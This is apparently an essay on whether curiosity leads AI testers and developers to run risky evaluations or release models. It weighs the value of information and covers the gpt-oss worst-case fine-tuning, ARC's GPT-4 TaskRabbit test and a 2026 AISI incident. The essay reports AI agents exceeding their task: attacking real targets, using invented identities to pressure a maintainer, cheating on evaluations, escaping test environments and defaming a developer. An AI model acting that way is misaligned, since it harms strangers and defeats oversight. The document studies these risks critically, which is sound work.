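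*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar order for regulators in the European Union, who may only require proportionate tests. Regulators would begin with cheap methods such as multiple-choice questions, because a model that clearly fails an easy version of a task is unlikely to manage the real task. They would move to more demanding tests if the early results were worrying or unclear. A test counts as necessary only if no other test is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burdens discussed in the paper are mostly the developer's money, time and inconvenience. If a test could hurt strangers, the comparison should also include the risk to them.

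### When nothing depends on the result

Now suppose the company has already decided to withhold the model, whatever the test reveals. The result then won't change what the company does, so the value of information is 0, but the test still costs 2. The same is true if the company has decided to release the model regardless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that the practical value of dangerous-capability tests depends on whether the findings inform decisions about deployment.

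A test can still be useful after the release date is settled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists other decisions that companies base on test results, including whether to add safeguards, restrict access or investigate further. The test's value is 0 only if its result can't change any of these decisions, which can happen even when people learn something from it. If a result could only move the estimated chance of danger from 4% to somewhere between 3% and 4.5%, a company choosing between releasing and withholding the model would release it whatever the result.

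When the value of information is 0, curiosity is the only reason left for wanting the answer. One way to represent it is to give the tester a bonus for each bit of information she learns, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The test then appeals to her if

*value of information + bonus × bits learned > share of the harm she counts × expected harm*

The bonus is a modelling device, and nobody has measured it in AI staff, but it shows how curious a tester would have to be. A 4% chance of danger contains 0.242 bits of uncertainty. If the tester counts all of the harm, her bonus must exceed 2 ÷ 0.242, or about 8.3 per bit. Very few people can be curious enough to value the answer to this one question at more than 2, a fifth of what a successful release would bring.

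If she counts only a tenth of the harm, because it falls on strangers, the necessary bonus drops to about 0.83 per bit. Indifference to strangers therefore matters as much here as curiosity does. It would also make her undervalue useful tests. When the release decision is still open, she would value the perfect test at 0.8 instead of 8.

A much smaller bonus can change a close decision. If the release decision is open and the test has a 4.2% chance of causing the loss, the test's expected harm is 8.4 and its expected benefit is 8. A tester who counts all of the harm should decline the test, but a bonus of 1.7 per bit would be enough to make her run it.

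### Whether people have such a bonus

In *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information*, Goh, Bennett and colleagues (2021) fitted a similar formula to the choices of 26 young adults. The participants could squeeze a handgrip to learn a lottery result early, but they couldn't change the result. The best of 21 models gave each person one weight for reducing uncertainty and another for good news. The average weight for reducing uncertainty was about 3 cents per unit, in lotteries that paid 5 cents on average. People differed in how uncertain they found the same odds, so ordinary bits were not the best measure of uncertainty.

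In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, people gave up winnings for useless information, and their desire for it did not fade over seven rounds of the task. A model that included each person's dislike of lingering uncertainty described 37 of the 40 participants better than one in which only money mattered.

Unlike these participants, who were choosing whether to get information, the tester is choosing whether to take a risk that brings information with it. Matthews, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *The availability of non-instrumental information increases risky decision-making*, studied this kind of choice using a five-window slot machine with a 50% chance of winning or losing up to 50 cents. Before deciding whether to accept each gamble, people saw how many windows would give true clues to the result. The clues appeared only after they accepted, and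 the result followed seconds later regardless. In the first experiment, people accepted 67% of gambles when no window was informative and 80% when all five were, compared with 61% and 84% in the third.

This is good laboratory evidence for the middle claim. The gambles were exactly fair, so accepting one carried no expected loss, and the prospect of useless information swayed people toward accepting. The experiments don't show that people would accept an expected loss for the same reason.

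They also suggest that a bonus per bit is a poor model of curiosity. People became more willing to gamble mainly as the number of informative windows rose from two to four, and they were slightly less willing with one than with none. The best-fitting model used the chance of settling the result early, not the number of bits. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, people paid an average of 1.06 cents for information about uncertain rewards, but also 0.72 cents when the reward was already certain. If testers are similar, a test likely to give a definite answer will tempt them more than the number of bits would suggest.

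### Knowledge for its own sake

Some philosophers would object that the formula gives no value to knowledge that has no practical use. Grimm (2008) cites Carl Hempel on our "sheer intellectual curiosity" and Alvin Goldman's view that people often want truth for its own sake. Miščević (2016), in *Epistemic Value. Curiosity, Knowledge and Response-Dependence*, goes further, arguing that curiosity gives knowledge its value, in the sense that a belief is worth having if a normally or ideally curious person would want it.

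People can want a truth for its own sake without its being valuable for its own sake. If it is valuable in that way, the company can add that value to the calculation and weigh it against everything else. In the example with a fixed decision, one fact about one model would need to be worth more than 2 in itself. That seems a lot for a fact nobody will use, and the stranger who bears the risk gets no share of the knowledge. Myrvold (2010), in *Epistemic Values and the Value of Learning*, proves a version of Good's theorem for this kind of value under certain assumptions, but it too applies only to learning that has no downside.

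### Uses that nobody can foresee

A more practical objection is that researchers can't know in advance what a finding will be good for. The log that changes nothing today might help someone design a safeguard next year. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows mathematically that when a person faces an additional decision, information becomes at least as valuable to them as it was before. Information is therefore rarely worth exactly 0 in real life. In the example, the test would be justified if its result had slightly more than a 1% chance of later preventing a loss of 200.

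But a tester could say this about any test, however dangerous. Unforeseen uses can also be harmful, as Bostrom's hazards show, so she can't count only the good ones. The company can usually wait. If someone finds a use for the result next year, the test can be run then, perhaps with better safeguards, and if no one does, nobody will have taken the risk. Waiting works less well if the company is about to delete the model, or if the safeguard would take years to build and the work has to start before anyone knows whether it is necessary.

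## Red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities

Running a test involves a series of choices, which the worked example reduced to whether a company tests at all. The tester picks a behaviour to look for, removes some safeguards, and decides what the model can access and when to stop. Each choice affects how much she learns and how much harm she might do. Curiosity probably influences these choices more than it influences the decision to test, because that decision usually needs a budget and a manager's approval, while nobody may notice if she widens the model's access partway through.

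### Choosing what to look for

A tester who wants evidence for a decision can start with the results that would change it. If the company would hold back a model that could break into a well-defended network unaided, she should test for that, and she can ignore behaviour that wouldn't change anyone's plans. Curiosity would draw her towards whatever surprised her last. In Golman's model, people pay more attention to a question after surprising news, and Oosterwijk's participants asked to see most of the violent photographs. A model that lies to a stranger is more interesting than one that leaks customers' addresses, but the leak could easily be the better reason to delay a launch.

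She can't just ignore surprises, though, because an odd line in a log is sometimes the first sign of a serious danger.

### Removing safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous activity. Testers have good reason to switch off these safeguards, because attackers may find a way round them and because testers cannot measure a model's knowledge if it refuses to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the researchers trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it beat the approximate score of human experts.

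Other safeguards don't interfere with measuring a model's skill. A tester can still learn whether a model can break into a practice network if a monitor cuts the connection when the model contacts a stranger, and probably also if the model is instructed to leave outsiders alone. If she only needs to know how skilled the model is, she should keep both safeguards. Curiosity would tempt her to remove them, because a less restricted model can do more unexpected things.

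If she wants to know whether the model would attack a stranger when nobody has told it not to, the instruction does get in the way. She should leave it out and use a pretend stranger.

### Giving access

Real attackers have the internet, so testing a model without it may understate what the model could do for them. Models can also recognise an artificial environment as a test, and they increasingly behave differently when they do. These are serious arguments for live internet access, but they seldom require full access. Wallace and colleagues let their model browse the web during hacking exercises but blocked sites that held the solutions. They did this to keep the scores valid, not to protect anyone, but it shows that testers can allow access to only part of the internet.

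In those exercises, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Stronger models may well use the internet better, but a tester who says her test needs live access can check that claim by comparing scores with and without the connection.

A curious tester would instead want live internet access because a test there could end in any number of ways, whereas an offline exercise has a limited number of endings, most of which its designer has already thought of.

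### Deciding when to stop

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests can establish only a lower bound on what a model is able to do. If a model fails a dangerous task, the tester still doesn't know that it can't do it. After a reassuring result there is therefore always a respectable argument, and often a good one, for trying again with better tools or more computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing power changed how capable agents appeared to be.

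A tester who needs evidence should stop when further runs are unlikely to change the decision. Wallace and colleagues came close to that point. After their main attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking, they tried several other methods. None raised its score by more than four percentage points or brought it up to the level of o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged acceptable.

AISI has published a tool called optstop that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves computing power, but a company may have an imprecise estimate of a model's skill and still be sure that it won't release the model. If curiosity follows uncertainty, as Golman's model predicts, the tester would be keen to continue in the same cases where the tool continues.

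A tester would most like to see what the model does next right after a bad result, when the reasons to stop are usually stronger. If one attack by the model on a stranger's computer is enough to block a release, a second adds risk but very little evidence.

### What red-teamers say about their motives

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 early red-teamers and reported their motives using "most" for more than half of them and "many" for between 7 and 13. By these definitions, more than half attacked models simply for fun, 7 to 13 named curiosity or play as a major motive, and about as many were worried about harm. The same person could be in all three groups.

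How the interviewees handled their results may be better evidence of their motives than what they said about themselves. Most had no organised way of recording their attempts or the models' answers, though many thought they should have one. They would have needed such records to support a decision, but not to satisfy their curiosity. The lack of records is what one would expect if many of them mainly wanted to see what would happen, but it doesn't prove much, because people with serious purposes often keep poor records too.

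Some red-teamers did have a use in mind for what they found. One wanted software companies to know that nobody could yet fix a particular weakness, and that they shouldn't build certain products until someone did. Another wanted the public to see how easily a clever opponent could defeat OpenAI's controls. Their findings could change someone's decisions, even if the search was also fun.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* gives a more sober picture, based on newer interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of test questions. Some became interested after seeing strangers defeat a chatbot's safeguards online, for example by getting it to discuss robbery. The study doesn't use curiosity as a category, but their interest sounds a lot like it. Others wanted to check compliance with the European Union's AI Act or build on a competition entry.

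Twenty of the 22 described red-teaming as exploration. One called the possible inputs a "giant space" that nobody could fully cross. That description is accurate, so the work has no natural end.

Neither group is much like the tester with the network connection. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students. The researchers invited 16 people from industry, but only three agreed, perhaps partly because companies keep this work confidential. Both studies therefore mostly lack the people who decide what an unreleased model is allowed to access.

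### A worst-case test before a release

In 2025, OpenAI designed its tests of gpt-oss to help it decide whether to publish the model's weights. The company couldn't recall the weights once they were published, and anyone with enough skill could retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so testing the model without retraining it would have missed the main danger.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance what freely available models could do in biology. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

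Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested gpt-oss by playing an attacker with expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI's framework also tracks whether a model can improve itself, which many researchers would find the most fascinating capability to test. The team left it out because gpt-oss was far below the threshold and a little more training was unlikely to get it there.

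The retrained model did worse than o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests, and beat it by one point on the remaining test. In tests with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose weights were already public. It never beat o3 at hacking. In simulated networks, no model completed any exercise without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

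It is harder to say how much the tests contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The researchers don't name a score that would have stopped the release, and they say the decision also took account of other evidence. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hope for a reassuring result. The researchers also admit that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might do better. But they didn't retrain the rival public models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

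The test was itself dangerous because the company had deliberately made a version of its model that was better at helping to create biological threats. If that version's weights had leaked, the test would have helped cause the harm it was meant to measure. The company didn't release that version and published only a general account of the training.

The choice of behaviours, the missing safeguards and the amount of effort all follow from the question about release, so it hardly matters even if the people involved were extremely curious about what they would find. An outsider can criticise all three without knowing anyone's motives.

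### The dispute over testing GPT-4

OpenAI had faced a similar question with less preparation two years earlier. Before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, test whether the model could act on its own to make money, copy itself to other computers and become hard to shut down. A researcher supervised the model step by step while it used a rented server. For the parts that involved deceiving people, ARC mostly used volunteers or its own staff. But it also let the model deal with someone who didn't know about the test, a worker on TaskRabbit, which is a site for hiring people to do small jobs. A researcher passed on the messages and could step in.

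Many readers were horrified. One compared the test to spraying a new strain of Ebola around an airport to see whether it would cause a pandemic. Another parodied the testers as people who give a virus everything it needs and then watch. That was about the closest any critic came to accusing them of curiosity. The critics wanted ARC to run the test on a machine with no outside connection.

In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Beth Barnes, who led ARC's testing team, said she would like someone to check potentially dangerous systems before anyone builds them, and certainly before they get access to the internet. Critics could share ARC's aim and still object that its testing introduced some of the danger it was meant to check for.

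ARC's defenders answered that OpenAI was going to release GPT-4 anyway. It planned to do so within weeks, and thousands of people at several companies were already using the model with much less care. A member of ARC argued that the test was far less likely than the release to lead to an AI takeover, and that underestimating a model was a bigger danger than an accident while testing it.

This is a good reply by the reasoning of the worked example, but only if the test could still have stopped the release. ARC's defenders said that OpenAI would have stopped if ARC had found something extremely dangerous. That may be true, but outsiders couldn't check. OpenAI also released a more capable version than the one ARC had tested. ARC's own side said that such tests couldn't yet give convincing evidence and were best seen as practice for later ones. Practice can be worth a small risk, but it is a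 weaker justification than the chance of stopping a dangerous launch.

The critics had a stronger argument about precedent. Several accepted that GPT-4 itself was harmless but feared that testers would use the same method on a model that wasn't. ARC's testing team, ARC Evals, later adopted stricter guidelines. Its *Managing risks of our own work* states that in a later set of experiments, staff were told to stop a run if the agent was about to deal with a person who hadn't consented, or to do anything unethical or illegal. They would then act out the person's response themselves. These guidelines had not applied to the TaskRabbit episode.

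The GPT-4 test had one side effect, which was different from the one its critics feared. The creator of Auto-GPT, an early program for turning language models into agents, said a published description of ARC's tests had inspired him. ARC Evals thought something similar would probably have appeared soon anyway.

ARC Evals also considered whether an agent could fool the person supervising it. It judged current agents too weak to do so, and said its own tests would show when more care was necessary. This works only if testers revise their precautions as fast as the models improve.

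### The UK cyber tests of July 2026

AISI did not do that in time. In July 2026 it ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent tries to solve a hacking challenge. It did 122 runs in total to compare a new range with an existing one.

AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI later found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, some of them against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human alertness had prevented it.

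Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are not reliable as stable rates, because most of the actions belonged to a single sequence and some agents used what an earlier one had left online.

AISI's decision to leave the classifiers off is the easiest of its choices to defend. The classifiers might have hidden the skill that the ranges were meant to measure, and Anthropic calls leaving them off standard for cybersecurity evaluations.

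The internet connection is harder to justify. AISI says it let agents download the tools they needed and matched the conditions in which a capable human attacker would work. Downloading tools requires access to only a limited number of sites. Matching an attacker's conditions requires more, but this exercise was meant to compare two simulated networks, neither of which was on the public internet. AISI also says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could have limited the connection.

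The agents also had no explicit instructions about what they were prohibited from doing online, which AISI's technical report lists as a possible cause of the attacks, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI says it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told. Such instructions might not have worked, but they would have been easy to add and would hardly have affected a comparison of two ranges. Some of the prompts also contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task.

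AISI had no monitoring built to watch the runs as they happened, so nobody could stop them early. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began checking within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour.

AISI explains the whole set-up by saying that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". In the worked example, raising the chance of danger from 4% to 30% turned a worthwhile test into a bad one. AISI hasn't published the original judgement, so outsiders can't tell whether it was reasonable at the time or how much the facts had changed since.

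### Whether AISI should have expected it

AISI says it "did not anticipate" the extent and severity of the agents' behaviour, and no published evidence contradicts this. Unless such evidence appears, the incident is not an example of the strong claim, which applies only when people expect net harm.

Testers can have good reason to expect harm without actually expecting it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that AISI had run the agents without restricting their network access. Given that and the missing filters, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. He was writing after the event, when such things look more obvious, but AISI did have some warning. On 21 July, four days before the behaviour began, it published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that cheats on an exercise won't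 necessarily deceive a stranger, but it has shown that it won't keep to the methods its testers intended.

Christopher Hsee's description of scientists who act without paying enough attention to risks fits the incident better than the strong claim does. But Hsee was asking whether curiosity causes that inattention, and the incident doesn't show that it did.

### Reactions to the incident

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. He defended the experiment as "good science and reasonable practice". He also told Scientific American, for its article *AI agents went rogue again*, that AISI was right to disclose the experiment but should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

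Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, was much less forgiving about the monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. He said nobody was monitoring the agents in this case, in the accidental connections at Anthropic and Meta, or when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment.

Hobbhahn and Martin both think AISI should have watched the runs, so they disagree less than their tone suggests. Hobbhahn thinks the experiment was sound but flawed by the lack of a monitor, while Martin thinks it should not have started without one. Martin's position is more convincing for tests with live access, because a monitor would have removed very little of the evidence and might have stopped the agents on the first day.

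Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to describing the agents as having "gone rogue", since they had hacked because AISI asked them to. She thinks that such language hides the human decisions behind the incident, and that the more immediate danger comes from people who deliberately give capable agents the tools and access to cause harm. AISI partly agrees, since it accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree.

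Mitchell's point doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents went outside the task even when they had everything they needed to solve it as intended. Hobbhahn emphasised that models from several developers now take unauthorised routes when these look useful, even though the companies have enormous financial reasons to prevent it. The models' tendencies made the attacks likely once AISI's choices had made them possible, and of these two causes, only AISI's choices could have been due to curiosity.

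Anthropic told Axios that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the internet access in its own tests to a mistake in an outside company's test environment, so of the two cases, only AISI's could involve curiosity about what an agent would do online.

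### Curiosity, habit or a wish for realism

Nobody has publicly attributed AISI's set-up to curiosity, and AISI, Hobbhahn, Martin, Mitchell and Willison don't mention it. People rarely give curiosity as the cause of an accident at work, so their silence isn't strong evidence against it, but nothing in the published accounts needs curiosity to explain it.

Habit best explains the accounts. AISI calls internet access standard in its cyber testing and, when describing what it would change, says this access had been a default. AISI applied an old judgement to new models. If habit was the cause, the settings in July should be nearly the same as those in earlier cyber tests, and there should be little written discussion of whether Mythos 5 needed different ones.

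If the reason for full internet access had been a sound wish for realism, someone would have written down what the test would miss without it, considered allowing only a short list of sites, and explained why that wasn't enough. Comparing scores from runs with and without the connection would help to show whether they were right. AISI's general argument about matching a human attacker is reasonable, but it applies to almost any cyber test, so it doesn't explain why this one needed the whole internet.

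If curiosity was responsible, the testers might have expanded the agents' access during the work, particularly after an odd result. They might have continued after answering their question, or turned down a simulation that would have answered it equally well. Their messages could show that they were looking forward to seeing what the agents would do online. The best test would be to check whether they gave more access to the models they found most interesting when the risks and purpose were the same.

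Two facts count slightly against curiosity as a cause. Nobody was watching the agents live, although a curious person would want to see what happened. This is weak evidence, because the testers could have read the logs later. The stronger evidence is that once staff discovered an agent was doing something new and remarkable, they stopped it within the hour instead of waiting to see how it would end. This shows that curiosity didn't outweigh their duty in an emergency, but it doesn't show whether curiosity influenced the earlier choice of settings.

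These explanations can also be true together. A tester may first choose a default setting for realism, or to see what an agent would do with a browser, and the setting may then remain because nobody questions it. If so, by July 2026 the people who ran the test could have put strangers at risk without any curiosity, just by leaving the settings unchanged.

Later work suggests that a simulation could have revealed much of the same behaviour. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. But AISI may have learned what to simulate from the incident, so it might not have been able to build the right simulation in July.

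AISI's internal records could settle some of this. AISI has said it intends to have METR, the organisation that grew out of ARC's testing team, carry out an independent review, and in August the two were still deciding what the review would cover. A review limited to the agents' behaviour would not establish motive. For that, METR would need to know who chose the internet setting and when, and to see what they wrote about it at the time.

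## Decisions to release

AISI's staff ended their runs within an hour of starting to check what was wrong, but someone who has published a model's weights can't recall them, because strangers already have copies. Far more people can release something than can run an expensive test. In 2019 a student with free access to Google's computers could set out to publish a copy of a leading language model, and in 2026 a hobbyist can give an agent its own accounts and leave it running. With so many people able to release things, a few curious ones might make the decision for everyone else.

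### One mistaken person is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. Each member wants to act only if the action would be good for the world, but they have to estimate its value, and their estimates contain errors. If the action is harmful, most members will probably see that, but the one with the highest estimate may not, and nobody else can stop them. The name echoes the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins it and pays too much.

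Suppose that *N* people could each release a harmful model, and that each has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking the release would do good. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

If any one of ten people can release a system, and each wrongly decides to do so 5% of the time, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of a release is about 40%.

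This model assumes that nobody is curious, greedy or careless, and that people are as likely to underestimate a release's value as to overestimate it. Curiosity can be added as a bonus, as it was in the decision to run a test. If the errors follow a bell curve, an error rate of 5% means that a person has to overestimate the release's value by at least 1.64 standard deviations before it looks worthwhile. A curiosity bonus of 0.36 standard deviations lowers this threshold to 1.28, and 10% of people make an error that large. If all ten people have this bonus, the chance of a release rises to about 65%.

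| People who could release the model | Chance of a release if each errs 5% of the time | Chance of a release if each errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 92% | 99.5% |

Nobody has measured such a bonus in people who release AI, but the table suggests that curiosity would most affect whether a model is released when few people could release it. With three such people, the bonus nearly doubles the chance that at least one of them does. With fifty, someone will almost certainly release the model even without the bonus, so curiosity mainly raises the expected number of releases, from 2.5 to 5.

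The risk also depends on how evenly curiosity is spread among the ten people. If only one of them has the small bonus, the total chance of release rises from 40% to 43%. But if one is curious enough to be as likely to release the model as not, the total is 68%, which is higher than if all ten had the small bonus. The curiosity of the most curious AI developers therefore matters most, and a survey of average curiosity would miss it.

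Independent errors are a strong assumption, because people in the same field read the same papers and talk to each other. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance of a release would be only 5%, or 10% with the bonus. Real groups are somewhere between fully independent errors and identical ones.

The curse also has a benefit. When many people could make a beneficial release, a few timid ones can't prevent it. Bostrom and colleagues admit that if you "backtest" their advice on history, it's unclear that following it would have helped, since a lot of progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its argument partly on this admission.

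Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that scholars in past ages were perhaps too deferential, so a push towards acting alone did some good, whereas modern science rewards originality and being first. This is plausible but would be hard to check. It also implies that ambition may contribute to the curse at least as much as curiosity does.

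*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people are wrong to apply the unilateralist's curse to everyone, because agents who allow for their own fallibility largely escape it. Such an agent would ask how good a release is likely to be, given that everyone else has decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high each person's estimate of an initiative's value should be before they act, in an example where good and bad initiatives are equally common. The threshold is 0.54 standard deviations above zero when two people could act, and one standard deviation when four could. Curiosity lowers this threshold, even though people should raise it when others could also act.

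### A student's copy of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that produced unusually fluent text. The company worried about misuse, particularly fake news, and at first published only a small version. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, set out to copy the largest version. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a blog post of 6 June 2019, he estimated that the work had taken him 200 hours and cost 600 to 800 euros. He wrote that he would publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

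Leahy explained his motives to Shevlane, whose doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, is based on interviews with AI researchers. He called himself a "curious hacker" who distrusted authority and assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. OpenAI's caution had also made the model more attractive to him, because it was "much cooler to do something scary" and because putting something off limits makes it "more enticing".

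The experiments with pens and shocks did not test the effect of a prohibition, since their participants were allowed to press whatever they liked. By Leahy's account, the closest thing he faced to a prohibition made him more tempted.

The other main factor was that Google gave him the computing power for free. Shevlane estimates that it would otherwise have cost $25,000 to $50,000, and notes that Google had a commercial interest in people building such models on its chips. In laboratory experiments, people want useless information less when it costs more. Google removed most of the expense, so its commercial interest helped the student follow his curiosity.

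Yet these are mostly motives for building the model, which Leahy could study without publishing it. He planned to publish it because he objected to secrecy and wasn't convinced that the model was dangerous. Publication would have taught him only what other people would do with it, and he didn't give that as a reason.

Within a day of his announcement, Leahy was on a call with OpenAI. Jack Clark, its head of policy, described possible misuses in more detail than the company had published and referred to Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the harms more seriously afterwards but still meant to go ahead. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, told him that releasing this model probably wouldn't do much harm but that the precedent was a concern. Later models could be truly dangerous,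 the researcher said, and their developers would need to be able to take their time without anyone mocking or undercutting them. Leahy agreed immediately, and on 13 June Leahy (2019) announced that he would not release the model.

By then he had also learned that the copy was poor. In the *Addendum* he published the same day, he compared his model with GPT-2 on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. On one, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model scored 109.47. He hadn't taken the time to evaluate it before his announcement, and wrote that he had "acted rashly". He gave up less by withholding a weak model than he would have with a strong one, but releasing it would also have done less harm, so the discovery doesn't explain his decision.

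He added that he thought he knew what had gone wrong and was "very tempted to continue tinkering", but would hold back for now. He was therefore still curious about the model after an argument had changed his mind about releasing it. His case supports the weak claim, that curiosity is among the motives of people who might release AI, but not the middle one, because curiosity didn't settle the decision.

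### What the other copiers did

Leahy's restraint made little difference, which is consistent with the curse. Ten weeks later Gokaslan and Cohen (2019), in *OpenGPT-2*, published a full-sized copy of GPT-2. They were graduate students at Brown University with no experience of building language models. They wrote that an overwhelming number of people could do the same, and that such models were the most effective way to counter machine-written text.

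In September the company Salesforce published a slightly larger model. It gave similar reasons and said it also wanted other scientists to be able to reproduce its work. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a model to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it, and had shared the largest version only with researchers who asked. Rowan Zellers, who led the work, told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", since researchers couldn't otherwise prepare a defence. His team now made that version public too, on the grounds that other large models were already public. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, and a person involved told Shevlane that the copies had contributed to the decision.

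Shevlane nevertheless calls OpenAI's approach a partial success, because it kept a comparable model out of malicious hands for about four to seven months.

This sequence doesn't fit the formula in two ways. The decisions weren't independent, because each release made the next one easier to justify. It also isn't clear that anybody made a mistake. The curse concerns releases that do more harm than good, and OpenAI found by November that the wave of machine-written disinformation it had feared had not appeared. None of those who released their models gave curiosity as a reason, though they may have been curious. They said they did it to help with defence or to let others check their work.

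Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a group that set out to build and publish a model like GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. The group wrote in *Why release a large language model* that it was "quite certain" the release would be good for society because it would make more safety research possible. This is an argument from instrumental information, but a model's publishers can't choose what others will want to learn from it.

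### Letting a bot loose to see what happens

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a researcher who makes videos about machine learning, took a model that EleutherAI had published, trained it further on three and a half years of posts from an especially toxic board on the forum 4chan, and released it on 4chan as a bot. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan*, he did this to see how users would react, which would make the case a very pure example of release out of curiosity. But that is the newsletter's description, and the words it quotes from Kilcher himself are "prank and light-hearted trolling". The two motives overlap, since a prankster also wants to see how people react, but someone who was only curious about that could have asked for volunteers.

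ChaosGPT is even harder to interpret. In April 2023 somebody gave Auto-GPT, an early agent program, a list of goals that included destroying humanity, and left it to run. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted some threats on Twitter, but achieved nothing. Whoever set it up stayed anonymous and doesn't seem to have given a serious explanation. They might have been curious, joking or trying to warn people. They could also reasonably expect the agent to fail, so the episode doesn't show what anyone would do with a capable one.

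A case from February 2026 is more informative because the person responsible explained himself. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, turned it down. The agent then researched him and published a roughly 1,100-word attack on his character. Its anonymous operator later came forward, and Shambaugh published the operator's explanation on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

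The operator said he set up the agent to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and thought of the project as "a kind of social experiment". He gave it very little supervision. When it told him about comments on its work, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He said he did not order the attack or read it beforehand. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that there was no agent at all.

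If the operator's account is true, curiosity was one of his motives for the release, but he didn't expect this harm, so his case isn't an example of the strong claim. He had thought about risks to himself. He ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected his personal data, and he switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. But the agent's instructions gave other people little protection beyond telling it not to "be an asshole" or leak private information, and they also told it not to stand down when it was right.

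The operator left the agent running for six more days after the attack, when he could no longer plead ignorance. Shambaugh suspects that he was "too interested in seeing their social experiment play out to pull the plug". If so, this would be the individual case closest to the strong claim, since the operator would have accepted a harm he could see in order to find out what happened next. But this is the victim's guess, and the operator didn't say why he waited. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he apologised to Shambaugh and said he had meant well. When the agent reported the bad reception, he told it only to act more professionally. He may have thought the trouble was over, since the agent had published an apology and attacked nobody else, or he may not have been paying attention.

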